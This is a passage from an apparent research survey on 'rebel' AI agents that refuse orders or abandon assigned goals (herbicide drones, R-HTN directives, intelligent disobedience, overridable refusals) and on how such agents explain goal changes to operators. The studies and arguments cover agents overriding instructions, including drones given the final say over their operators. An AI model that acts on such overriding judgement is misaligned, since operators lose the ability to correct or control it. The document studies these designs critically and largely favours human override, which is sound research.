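Aha and Coman work on the broader idea of *rebel agents*, which can challenge how others behave as well as refuse commands. They use "rebellion" for everything from reluctance to outright refusal and classify it along three dimensions. It can be explicit or implicit, it can concern the agent's own behaviour or someone else's, and it can be reactive (answering a request) or proactive (raised by the agent itself). The walking robot's refusal was explicit, reactive and about its own behaviour, a combination that counts as *non-compliance*. A wingman that warned its pilot against a dangerous course would be objecting proactively to someone else's behaviour.

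They divide an episode into four stages. In *pre-rebellion*, the agent notices changes that bear on its motivation. In *deliberation*, it decides whether to rebel, and in *execution*, it rebels. In *post-rebellion*, it responds to the other party's reaction by insisting or giving way. Two kinds of factor influence the decision. *Motivating factors*, such as safety, provide the drive to rebel. *Supporting factors*, such as whether the agent expects the objection to work, affect whether and how it acts on that drive. An operator therefore cannot conclude that an agent had no concerns just because it never objected on earlier flights.

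Some of the motives Aha and Coman list would not persuade many operators. One is self-actualisation, as when an agent objects to a task that does not suit its strengths or would teach it nothing. It may be sensible to raise this objection before a mission, but it is hard to imagine an operator approving of an agent abandoning a survey halfway through for that reason.

Boggs and colleagues built an agent that goes through three of the four stages, all except pre-rebellion. Drones spray herbicide on invasive plants in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, and a simulated operator chooses the targets. The spray kills everything within one square, including endangered plants. If an endangered plant is in range, the drone tells the operator that it objects, names the plants at risk and suggests other targets if it can find any. The operator can choose one of these or insist on the original target. If the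 operator insists, the drone can still refuse, because Boggs and colleagues gave it the final say.

Boggs and colleagues describe this as maximising a score that combines benefits and harms, rather than following a rule that forbids all harm. But the simulated drone decides without calculating this score. It objects whenever an endangered plant is in range, and random draws determine whether the operator insists and whether the drone then gives way. The draws are weighted by the operator's "resolve" and the drone's "rebelliousness", each from 0 to 1. The name "rebelliousness" is misleading, because a drone with a value of 1 always gives way.

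Boggs and colleagues tried five values of each weight on maps with different numbers and mixtures of plants. Drones that persisted more often saved more endangered plants and removed fewer invasive ones. Varying rebelliousness over its full range changed the percentages of plants saved and removed by about 20 points, and varying the operator's resolve changed them by about 60. Resolve matters more because the drone needs to persist only after the operator overrules it. Persistence improved the score when saving endangered plants counted double, lowered it when removing invasive plants counted double, and made no difference when the two counted equally.

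The ideal amount of rebellion therefore depends on how much someone values each kind of plant, which is what the drone and its operator disagree about. The experiment also can't show whether the drone's reasons were useful. A real operator might insist when one endangered plant stood among many invasive ones and give way when the proportions were reversed. The experiment chose at random whether the operator insisted, so the drone's messages had no effect on that decision.

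Mohammad and colleagues use the same kind of world, but their agent refuses for a reason an operator could check by counting goals, instead of at random. It expects the goals it has achieved to stay achieved. If spraying a target would undo goals that are already satisfied, such as keeping native plants alive, the agent tells the human and drops that target. In 2,000 random scenarios with between 1 and 20 goals each, this agent achieved a larger share of its goals than one that never refused. However, it starts checking for such conflicts only after it has undone one goal, so in the worked example it kills a native plant before it learns to object. Counting goals also treats them all as equally important, though the operator may value some more than others.

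### Directives in R-HTN

*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) focuses on standing constraints, which it calls *directives*. R-HTN stands for a rebellious version of hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a job into named tasks. Briggs and Scheutz use "directive" for an order from a person, but here it means a rule that the designers build into the agent. A directive is a function δ: S → {True, False} that returns True when a state s breaks the rule, for example when a drone is inside a hazardous "red zone".

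The agent can apply the test to its current state s or to a future state. If δ(s) = True, it is already breaking the rule. If δ(πn(s)) = True, where πn(s) is the state its next n actions would lead to, it is going to break the rule and can look for a repaired plan π′ that avoids the breach and still reaches the operator's goal g.

The algorithm runs these tests before each action and looks one step ahead. Suppose a drone's next move is down, into a red zone, and it could also go up, left or right. It takes the safe move that leaves it closest to its destination, then plans again. If the zone disappears, it can return to the direct route.

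Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared three agents. The *compliant* agent ignores the directives and follows orders. The *nonadaptive* agent stops when its next move would break a directive and waits for a new command. The *adaptive* agent looks for an alternative instead.

In the first test, five drones crossed a 20 × 20 grid with ten red zones. The researchers varied the probability that the zones jumped to new places from 0 to 50% per time step. Each drone started with 38 points and lost one for an ordinary move and 20 for a move into, out of or within a red zone. A drone with no points left had to stop. On average, the adaptive drones reached 4 to 4.5 of their five destinations, compared with 2 to 3 for the compliant drones and 2 to 2.5 for the nonadaptive ones. Only the compliant drones broke the rule, four to six times per run.

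The second test used a video game character who had to collect gold on a map with monsters. The designers made the adaptive version cowardly, so it walked around monsters and gave up on any gold that had a monster on top of it. It never died, while the compliant version died in more than half of the games. Giving up on gold is a goal change, whereas the drones' detours were only changes of plan. Even so, the drones' operator would have expected the shortest route and would not have known where the zones had moved.

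The agent broke no rules, but the setup made this easier. Red zones never appeared on top of a drone, every move had a certain outcome, and the agent tested each move before making it. The result shows that the software applies its rules correctly under these conditions. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a drone has to cross a red zone to avoid crashing, but leave it to later work.

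The user in both tests was a program that picked destinations at random, so the experiments don't show whether a person would have accepted the detours. They were also unfair to the nonadaptive agent, which stopped so that someone could give it a new command. Nobody was there to tell it to go around the zone, and it scored as though it had abandoned its goal.

R-HTN agents do not explain their actions to the user. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues list explanations as future work, along with a way for the user to override the agent. The algorithm already produces much of what an explanation would need, because it identifies the directive it was about to break and the action that would have broken it. But when an action would break two directives, the agent picks one arbitrarily and repairs its plan for that one. An explanation based on that choice might name a minor directive and leave out the one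 the operator cared about.

### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car is disobeying its owner, but it still serves the owner's purpose. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, presents a five-step model of it for machines, which she developed with Peter Stone:

1. The agent has standing *global objectives*, such as keeping its owner safe.
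2. It works out the owner's *local objective*, which is what the current instruction is meant to achieve.
3. It infers the *plan* by which the owner intends to achieve this.
4. It checks whether the plan is *consistent* with both kinds of objective.
5. If there is a conflict, it *mediates* by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the instruction.

The third step goes beyond what Briggs and Scheutz's robot does. Mirsky describes a guide robot whose owner asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing the owner cannot safely use. Checking the turn alone would reveal no problem, but a robot that has inferred the whole route can suggest a different one before the turn, while the owner still has a choice.

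The robot may also infer the wrong plan. The owner may want to take that turn to post a letter and then come back. If the robot refused and said only "that route is dangerous", it would be giving a true reason about a route the owner did not mean to take. The justification therefore has to include the plan the robot attributed to the owner, who is best placed to check it.

Mirsky suggests that research into such machines start with cases in which the agent and its teammates fully share their objectives, such as guide robots, and leave areas like law enforcement for later. She says designers should clearly define where an agent may act on its own, and humans should keep ultimate control. She assigns that control to the designers, who set the thresholds for disobedience in advance, so the person being disobeyed may be unable to intervene at the time. She also warns that people could exploit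 an ability to disobey, since users who can persuade a system to ignore instructions may persuade it to ignore its safeguards too.

### Refusals the operator may overrule

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no implementation, argues that a machine should be able to refuse an order only if it can also justify the refusal. It also argues that people should be able to overrule some refusals, because machines are sometimes wrong.

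In their scheme, a machine checks whether the order is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks any norms, and finally whether it would be an efficient use of the machine's time. A refusal on feasibility grounds needs a trace of what the machine attempted and observed, and one on safety grounds needs a safety analysis. A refusal based on norms needs the norm and the reason it exists, and one based on efficiency needs details of who is responsible for what. They expect a justification to show why the machine made its decision and why no other was possible.

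Whether the user can overrule the refusal depends on the ground:

- *Infeasible*: no, because insisting will not make the task possible.
- *Dangerous to others nearby*: no, because they cannot consent to the risk.
- *Dangerous to the user*: yes, because a person may accept a risk to themselves.
- *Dangerous to the machine*, or *inefficient*: only in an emergency.
- *Illegal, unethical or antisocial*: yes, if the user understands which norm the machine will break and accepts liability.

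One example is a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn when its passenger needs to get to a hospital. The passenger may well be right to override the refusal, and a machine that nobody could overrule would be worse than one that people could.

The scheme is less convincing in other cases. Slavkovik and colleagues say that the owner of a robot guide dog should have no choice when it refuses to step in front of a car running a red light. But they later argue that people should be able to overrule a refusal when the danger is mainly to themselves, as it is here. Perhaps the difference is that a blind owner has not seen the car and so has not knowingly accepted the risk. If so, whether someone can overrule the machine should depend on whether they know why it refused.

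The rule on unethical orders is harder to defend. In another of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. Under the scheme, its user could force it to send them by accepting liability. The recipients have not consented, which is the same reason Slavkovik and colleagues give for not letting users overrule a refusal that protects bystanders.

A drone's supervisor can also overrule a refusal more easily than a goal change. A refusal leaves the situation as it was while the two sides argue, but an airlift already under way uses fuel that the operator cannot get back.

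### Stop and ask, or act and explain

Some designers would rather have the machine stop, say why and wait for instructions when it cannot or should not carry out its order. It would never replace the goal itself. Waiting helps because the operator may know something the machine cannot sense, and a wrong diagnosis does less damage if the machine has not yet acted on it. It also keeps responsibility with the person who gives the next order. The walking robot follows this design. It says why it refuses and stays put until the person promises to catch it. The nonadaptive agent in R-HTN also stops and waits, but it does not say why.

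The US Defense Department applies a similar principle to weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Neither option lets the weapon choose a new objective on its own.

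That edition may soon be replaced. In March, Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the most recent update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the secretary of defense to issue a new version within 90 days, or by 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 2023 wording applies unless a newer edition has replaced it.

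The main objection to stopping is that it can also cause harm. A vehicle that halts on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and the driver at the crash may die while the drone waits for an answer. Asking also requires someone who can reply. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite experiments in which people controlling several drones often failed to reroute them when the airspace ahead became restricted. An operator that busy may not answer a question either, and five drones stopping to ask at once would add to the operator's workload.

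NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, foresees AI systems starting actions while a human monitors them, whereas humans start them now. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under the arrangement the doctrine foresees, the supervisor would decide only whether to interrupt an action and would have less time to consider the machine's reasons.

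The two positions are easier to reconcile case by case than in general. Ethical concerns and conflicting orders are good candidates for asking the operator, because the machine lacks the operator's judgement. An imminent collision is a good candidate for acting, because there is no time to ask and the operator would almost certainly approve. The crash falls between these cases. A drone could hover over the wreck for a minute, report what it sees and say that it will begin the airlift unless the operator objects. That would use a little fuel and delay the driver's rescue by a minute, but it would give the operator a chance to say if an ambulance is already on its way.

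## Answering the operator's questions from the agent's record

The drone's record of its abandoned delivery has eleven entries, some with long lists of expected positions and fuel levels. An operator with one question and little time can't read the whole record, so a program has to find the entries that answer the question and put them into words the operator understands.

### Layers of questions

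Dannenhauer and colleagues propose sorting the possible questions into nested layers. The outermost layer covers goal reasoning as a whole, the next covers separate mechanisms, such as discrepancy detection, and the one inside that covers the structures each mechanism uses. The agent works out which layer a question belongs to, answers from that part of its record, and goes one layer deeper if the operator asks again.

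They illustrate this with a short dialogue about an abandoned goal. The operator asks why the agent abandoned it, and the agent answers that it detected a discrepancy it could not resolve. Asked why not, it answers that it could not execute an action on which part of the goal depended. The second answer comes from a *dependency graph*, which links each action to the later steps and goal conditions that rely on it. Suppose the drone's gripper jams over the drop-off point. The graph shows that only releasing the parcel can put it at its address, so the jam ends the delivery, though a camera fault might not.

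The first answer in the dialogue is of little use to an operator, because "unresolvable discrepancy" names a condition in the software. "My gripper is jammed" would have been a better first answer. The scheme finds the right layer, but wording the answer for the listener is a separate task that it doesn't do.

The agent can also trace a decision backwards. If an operator asks why it adopted a new goal, it can cite its diagnosis (there is an obstacle), then the discrepancy behind the diagnosis (action 7 of the plan failed), and then the planner's reason for choosing that plan (it was the most efficient). An operator who disagrees with the new goal can see which of these steps to dispute.

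This becomes harder when the agent has changed its goal more than once. If the operator asks the drone why it didn't deliver the parcel, its record contains two relevant entries, the deferral at the crash and the decision at the hospital to drop the delivery. A program that retrieves only the latest entry would leave out the airlift. Dannenhauer and colleagues list as an open question how to combine several such explanations into one that people can digest, and their layered scheme is only a preliminary outline.

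They also knew of no planning agent that could reject a goal and explain why. A later agent, built by Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux in 2020, tells the human when it drops a target, while the R-HTN agents of 2026 work around their rules without explaining why.

The same laboratory sketched a more compact form of answer in 2018. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Learning from Exploration*, describe an agent that divides its time between its supervisor's requests and exploring to learn how its own actions work. Its explanation is a triple ⟨rationale, goal, plan⟩, in which the rationale is one of four labels:

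- *Urgency*: the supervisor's request is too pressing for the agent to learn more first.
- *Failure*: the agent can't find a plan for the request, so it explores instead.
- *Idle, voyaging*: it has no task and is visiting a new area.
- *Idle, experimenting*: it has no task and is trying out actions whose effects it can't yet predict.

When an agent gives "failure" as its rationale, the supervisor learns that it has departed from a request, but not what it would need to know to find a plan. The researchers acknowledge that the triple reveals little about what the agent has failed to learn. They suggest also showing the supervisor the options the agent believes it has, since a missing option would point to what it hasn't learned. They tested how well the agent learned to move around in a video game, but they did not test the explanations.

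### Beliefs, desires and valuings

Another line of research starts from how people explain their own actions. A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent stores beliefs about the world, longer-term goals (desires), and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions). It typically keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals that explain a given action (Sado, Loo et al., 2021, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*).

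The same action can have more than one correct explanation. In an example from Sado and colleagues, a boy's opening a window can be explained by his belief that someone was outside or by his wish to see who it was. Both make sense of the action, but a listener could check only the belief by looking out.

An agent's beliefs and goals also don't explain why it chose one option over others available to it. Michael Winikoff and his colleagues therefore added *valuings*, which are preferences between options. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes the method using a *goal-plan tree*, in which each goal either requires all the items below it or offers a choice among them, with actions at the ends of the branches.

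His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee in the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card. It can use the pod machine in a colleague's office if the colleague, Ann, is there, or it can buy good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it took the card, the software collects four kinds of factor:

1. *Desires*: the goals above the action in the tree. Here, the agent wanted kitchen coffee.
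2. *Beliefs that made the action possible*: the preconditions of the action and of the actions before it, and the conditions on its branch. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available.
3. *Beliefs that ruled out other options*: Ann was not in her office.
4. *Valuings*: the options that were open but that the agent ranked lower. It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

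These six factors all correctly explain why the agent picked up a card, but most people who asked would want only one or two of them.

### Why this rather than that

People often ask "why X?" when they mean "why X rather than F?", where F is what they expected. Winikoff calls F the *foil* and uses it to filter the full answer:

- The software drops any desire or condition attached to a goal that lies above both X and F, because it would have been the same either way.
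- It drops the preconditions of the actions before X.
- It keeps the ruled-out options and valuings only from the point where the paths to X and F divide, and from there down to X.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the two factors left are that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

The foil F must be something the agent could have done but didn't. The software checks this by looking for a choice in the tree where one branch could start with X and another with F. If the person doesn't name a foil, the software finds all the valid ones and keeps every factor relevant to at least one of them.

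To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the two for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant as the full one grew.

A contrast probably removes fewer factors from the explanation of a goal change, because the number removed depends on where the two paths divide. If someone asks the coffee drinker why it took its card instead of going to the shop, the rules keep all six factors, because the paths divide at the top of the tree. A question with no foil still keeps all six, since the shop is one of the valid foils. Delivering a parcel and rescuing a driver also divide at the top of a drone's tree, so contrasting them would remove the drone's reasons for picking up the parcel but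 little else.

Two other features of the method could mislead a supervisor. First, it leaves out earlier actions because Winikoff assumes that the person is asking about the first thing that surprised them. An operator who notices only that the drone is flying home without delivering the parcel, and asks why, would hear about the low fuel but not about the airlift. Second, the software reports a valuing only when the agent has a free choice between options. If the designers wrote "save lives first, then deliver" as a fixed order, the answer would mention the injured driver but not the ranking, which the operator might want to dispute.

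Winikoff's method, too, explains actions rather than the selection of goals. He names 2023 work by Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla as the closest to his own. It covers contrastive explanations of why an agent selected one goal over another.

### Winikoff's study of 104 people

Winikoff then tested whether people prefer contrastive answers and whether the answers help them. He recruited participants online and received 161 responses. He removed 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose two trust ratings were inconsistent, which left 104. He had randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

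Participants read three short scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Each scenario described the situation and what the machine did, followed by the explanation, if there was one. Participants then rated their trust in the machine and said whether it had done what it should (yes, no or unsure). Those who had been given an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding. After each set of three scenarios, everyone filled in a longer trust questionnaire. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario.

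| What the machine did | Explanation people preferred | Belief that the machine did the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
| Mixed by hand, having no mixer | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Flew towards a charging station after accepting a request to guide a responder | Full | Lower with full than with none |
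| Handed over supplies | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| Flew to the depot to collect supplies | Opinions divided | No significant difference |

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both machines. Median trust scores on a five-point scale were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the quality or level of detail of their explanations. Participants reported better understanding with contrastive answers in only one of six scenarios, which could easily be chance.

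Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. With the spatula and the charging station, people who read the full explanation were less likely to believe that the machine had done the right thing than people who read no explanation, even though most participants preferred the full version when they saw both. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues of a health app for children with diabetes, in which explanations made people less likely to follow the system's recommendations.

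The wording of the explanations may account for some of these results. The charging station scenario is the closest to a goal change, because the drone left a task it had accepted. The full explanation listed a low battery, a goal of supporting search and rescue, not being at the charging station and not having received new requests, but it didn't mention the responder whom the drone was supposed to guide. The contrastive version explained that the drone was flying rather than already charging because it had not yet reached the station. Few readers would have asked about that, and most would have wanted to know why the drone wasn't guiding the responder. Winikoff makes a similar point about the pancake, where the foil was tossing it in the air, so the answer left out that the pancake was ready to turn. In the two supply scenarios, the full explanation cited a task of guiding the responder,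 although the request was to deliver supplies.

The explanations in the study also had little to add, because every participant had already read a description of the situation. People who received no explanation of the flight to the charging station still knew that the battery was low. A supervisor far from the drone often lacks such information, so the finding that explanations add nothing may not apply to them. The study also cannot show whether people notice a bad decision, because Winikoff treats the systems as trustworthy. A higher rating shows only that people accepted what the machine did.

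A driving study by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, comes closer to measuring judgement. Contrastive answers did not significantly improve participants' understanding compared with ordinary "why" answers, but they made participants significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### A rover that offers a picture

To check a belief that an agent reports, an operator needs evidence beyond the report itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) presents a system that could supply this evidence. All sensor data and high-level decisions go through one component, the *Central Executive*, which contains a BDI agent and an *Explainer*. The agent chooses among plans that people wrote in advance. The Explainer stores the raw sensor readings, the beliefs the agent drew from them,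 and which event triggered which plan. Other parts of the system can communicate directly as long as the Central Executive receives the same information.

In one example, a wheeled rover patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. When the operator asks why it went to C rather than B, the rover answers that its sensors show an obstacle between A and B, and that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles. It could also show the operator an image of the obstacle to check.

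The image matters because the weakest step may be the one that turned sensor data into the belief "obstacle". The agent can use machine learning for tasks such as vision but not for high-level decisions, so its recorded reasoning can be logically correct even when there is no obstacle. A shadow mistaken for an obstacle would produce the same log entry as a fallen drum. An operator with the picture could tell the difference and send the rover on to B.

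The rover's answer still covers only why it didn't go to B. It leaves out why the rover chose C over waiting or finding a way around, and whether it will come back to B. An inspector who needs a reading from B would have to ask.

Luckcuck and colleagues also want the system to answer questions about things it has not done. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer would have the agent do an internal dry run of the instruction and report what blocked it, for instance that X is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. This would require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. An operator who had asked the delivery drone before take-off why it couldn't fly over the lake might have learned that it avoids water, with time to plan around that. The architecture has not been implemented, so nobody has yet shown that operators would ask such questions or benefit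 from the answers.

### When the agent keeps no record

A goal-driven or BDI agent can consult its own log, but many machines that learned their behaviour have no entries labelled "goal" or "belief". In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a short summary of doctoral research at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Montese (2026) tries to infer an agent's priorities from its actions.

Montese gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in, so it brakes to a halt. She would like the car to explain that it had intended to change lanes and stay safe, believed it could do both, and put safety first once it detected the other vehicle. This answer gives both intentions and when they came into conflict, which is what an operator needs to know about a goal change. Montese knows of no existing method that answers questions about several intentions at once,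 and her own work on this is still in progress.

The method that she is extending builds a graph from observations of the agent. Each node is a type of situation s, and each link has the probability that the agent takes action a and ends up in s′:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

The researcher proposes a desire d, such as stopping at a stop sign. The agent's intention I_d(s) is the probability that it will fulfil d starting from state s, summed over all the paths that fulfil it. If the value is high for the desire to avoid a collision, the software can answer that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid one.

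This number combines what the agent tends to choose, P(a | s), with what its actions can lead to, P(s′ | s, a), and an operator would want to keep the two apart. A drone's intention to deliver a parcel could be low because it has other priorities or because it has run out of fuel. Montese therefore calculates a *potential intention*, the highest value the intention could reach if the agent chose every action to fulfil that desire. If a drone over the crash has an intention of 0.1 to deliver the parcel and a potential intention of 0.9, it could deliver but is choosing not to. If both values are close to zero at the hospital, it can no longer deliver.

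An estimate like this describes how the agent usually behaves, and it needs many observations to be reliable, but a drone may encounter only one serious car crash in its working life. The method also measures only desires the researcher has already thought of, and a researcher who expected only deliveries would not have thought to test for rescues.

### When the operator is the reason

*Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, by Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, describes a robot that estimates how much its human teammates trust it and adapts its behaviour to seem more trustworthy. Floyd and Aha (2017) extended the robot to explain why it adapted. The robot uses *case-based reasoning*, handling a new situation by reusing what it stored about similar ones. Its explanations draw on the same stored cases, so it doesn't need to collect extra knowledge.

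In simulated scenarios, the explanations closely matched the operator's assessment of the robot's behaviour. This is useful because an operator can check such an explanation from memory. If a patrol robot says that it slowed down because its supervisor thought it was missing things, the supervisor knows whether they thought so. But the match shows only that the robot correctly identified the operator's opinion, and the explanation would match just as well if the supervisor was wrong to want a slower patrol.

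### Comparing the forms of answer

The table applies four forms of answer to the moment when the drone abandons its delivery for the crash victim.

| Form | The drone's answer | Length | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | "A car has crashed and the driver looks badly hurt." | Grows with the number of conditions behind the decision | The crash and the injuries, if the drone sends an image |
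| Goal | "I want to get the driver to a hospital." | Usually one clause | Whether the flight path fits, though it may fit other goals too |
| Preference | "I rank saving a life above delivering parcels." | One comparison for each option it turned down | The ranking, against the drone's settings |
| Contrast | "I'm not delivering the parcel because the driver is badly hurt and a life comes first." | Shortest when the options divide low in the tree | The beliefs and preferences it includes, and whether the foil is the right one |

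A goal is the quickest explanation to state but the least useful for judging a departure. If the drone says "I want to get the driver to a hospital," the operator knows what it will do next, which helps in deciding whether to stop it, but not the grounds for its decision. Stating a belief gives grounds but leaves out the drone's priorities, which the operator may dispute.

A preference is the only one of the four that an operator can check before the drone takes off, because the ranking exists before any crash. An operator who already knows the preference needs only the belief during the flight. One who doesn't needs both, and a contrastive answer can give both in one sentence if the software has the right foil. Winikoff recommends letting the user state the foil explicitly. The drone's software could also take it from the record, since the most likely foil is the order the operator gave.

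## Explaining a goal change by comparing plans and models

An agent's record shows which options it rejected, but the operator may ask about an option the agent never considered. If the agent has a planner, it can work out how that option would have compared with the one it chose. This comparison is the core of *explainable planning*, a set of methods for justifying a planner's output. These methods work well for explaining a change of plan but less well for explaining a change of goal.

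### Asking the planner for the alternative

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes the basic procedure. The software follows the plan to the point where the person would have acted differently, inserts the person's choice, plans again from there and compares the two plans.

Fox and colleagues try plan comparison on two planetary rovers whose joint schedule takes 53 time units. Rover 0 collects a rock sample, and a user asks why Rover 1 doesn't do it. The researchers remove Rover 0's sampling action and plan again. The new schedule takes 63 units and gives Rover 1 all the work, so the original choice saved ten units. When the user asks why Rover 1 now does everything, the researchers require Rover 0 to do something, and the planner adds a pointless drive. When they require Rover 0 to achieve a goal other than the sample, the planner finds no plan.

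None of these comparisons gives the underlying reason, which is that Rover 0 can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the right camera. Fox and colleagues take that reason from the problem description. The planner can also undermine a comparison by undoing the person's suggested action and returning to its original plan, which makes the suggestion look like a waste of time.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) turns the procedure into a general method. The software translates a question into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem. Any plan that meets the constraint also solves the original problem, so the comparison is between two ways of doing the same task. In a warehouse example, a user asks why an agent called Tom sets up a shelf so early. If Tom must do it at least eight minutes later, Tom is in the way when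 a second agent brings the pallet, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes late.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive questions about particular decisions, and the most common, with 75 instances, was why the plan included a particular action. The method supports seven types of question, all about which actions the plan contains and when. It assumes that the user and the planner have the same goal. It could explain the drone's detour around the lake, but it couldn't answer an operator who asks about the crash, because that question is about the goal.

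The operator could still make the original order the constraint and have the planner look for a plan that delivers the parcel. If it finds one, the operator can see that plan's drawbacks. If it doesn't, the agent has to justify giving up the goal.

### Why refusing a goal is harder to justify

An agent can defend an action by showing that one alternative is worse. To defend giving up a goal as impossible, it has to claim that no plan reaches the goal from the current state within the limits on fuel, time and safety. The drone's scripted reason for not delivering after the airlift, "I was unable to generate a plan", is a weaker claim, because a planner can run out of time even when a plan exists.

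Krarup and colleagues ran into this when they tested their method on 840 constrained problems, usually with a limit of three minutes each. The planner found no solution to 86 of them, and the researchers judged it infeasible to determine whether those problems had solutions. An operator whose question led to one of them would learn only that the search had failed.

According to Fox and colleagues, planners are generally poor at proving that a problem has no solution. Model checkers, which examine every state a system can reach, can sometimes prove this, but it is very hard to turn an exhaustive search into a short argument that a person can follow. For problems with numerical quantities such as fuel, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a solution exists.

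Some refusals have short proofs. If even a straight flight to the drop-off takes eight units of fuel and the drone has six, there is no need to search through possible plans to show that the delivery is impossible, and the operator can check the claim against the fuel gauge.

Many goal changes happen when the original goal is still achievable. At the crash, the drone could still have delivered the parcel, but it claimed that no plan for doing so was acceptable. Whether a plan is acceptable depends on how much each goal matters, and a planner can't learn that by searching for plans.

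### Naming the subgoal that is out of reach

Explaining why the current plan no longer works is much easier than showing that every other plan would fail too. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software lists the facts its plan depends on. At time 215, the vehicle observed that two waypoints were not connected, and the list showed that a movement planned for time 401 needed that connection. This justified planning again, well before the problem would have stopped the vehicle, but other plans might still have worked.

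Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) address that harder claim in *Why Couldn't You do that?* by looking for a subgoal that every plan must achieve and that the agent can't reach. In their example, a taxi service refuses to pick up four friends in one car. The taxi would have to carry three passengers before it could carry four, and a new city rule limits taxis to two.

The software finds such a subgoal in three steps:

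1. It leaves details out of the model until the problem becomes solvable. For a rover on a blocked map, it might ignore the rocks.
2. It identifies the subgoals that every plan in this simplified model passes through.
3. It restores just enough detail to make the problem unsolvable again, and reports the first subgoal that is now out of reach, together with the restored details.

Leaving out details in this way never removes a plan, because any plan that works among the rocks also works without them. So if every plan for the simplified problem needs a certain subgoal, every real plan needs it too. Likewise, if a few details make the problem unsolvable, it stays unsolvable when the software adds the rest. The software still has to prove that the simplified problem has no solution, but that is a smaller task, and a person can follow the result. Earlier methods produced certificates for other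 programs to check.

After the airlift, the drone could use this form of answer by saying, "I can't get to the drop-off with enough fuel left to fly home." The operator could then send someone to collect it. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to systems that combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities, but still describes the explanation of unsolvable problems as "largely open and understudied".

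### Showing which goals conflict

When an agent can achieve each of its goals but not all of them together, it can tell the operator which ones conflict. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, compute *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*, sets of goals that no plan can achieve together although every smaller subset is achievable. In their example, two trucks, each with three units of fuel, deliver packages. A user who asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the café is told that if it did, either package 3 would go undelivered or packages 2 and 3 could not travel on the same truck.

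In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) also compute *minimal correction sets*. Each one is a set of goals that the user could give up to make the rest achievable, where giving up only some of them would not be enough.

The fuel figures below are illustrative. The drone hovers over the crash with the parcel on board and 24 units of fuel, and it already has data on how much fuel it needs to carry a person.

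| Flight | Fuel |
|---|---|
| Crash to drop-off | 3 |
| Crash to hospital | 4 empty, 10 with the driver |
| Hospital to drop-off | 5 |
| Hospital to home | 9 |
| Drop-off to home | 11 |

The drone's goals are rescue, delivery and return. Rescuing the driver first takes 10 + 5 + 11 = 26 units, and delivering first and coming back for the driver takes 3 + 3 + 10 + 9 = 25, so the drone can't achieve all three goals. It can achieve any two, since rescue and return take 19 units, delivery and return take 14, and rescue and delivery take 15. The minimal conflict therefore contains all three goals, and giving up any one of them resolves it.

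This reveals an option missing from the scripted dialogue. The drone could take the driver to the hospital, deliver the parcel and land at the drop-off until someone collects it. An operator with a van nearby might well prefer that, but wouldn't learn of it from an answer that only compared the rescue with the delivery.

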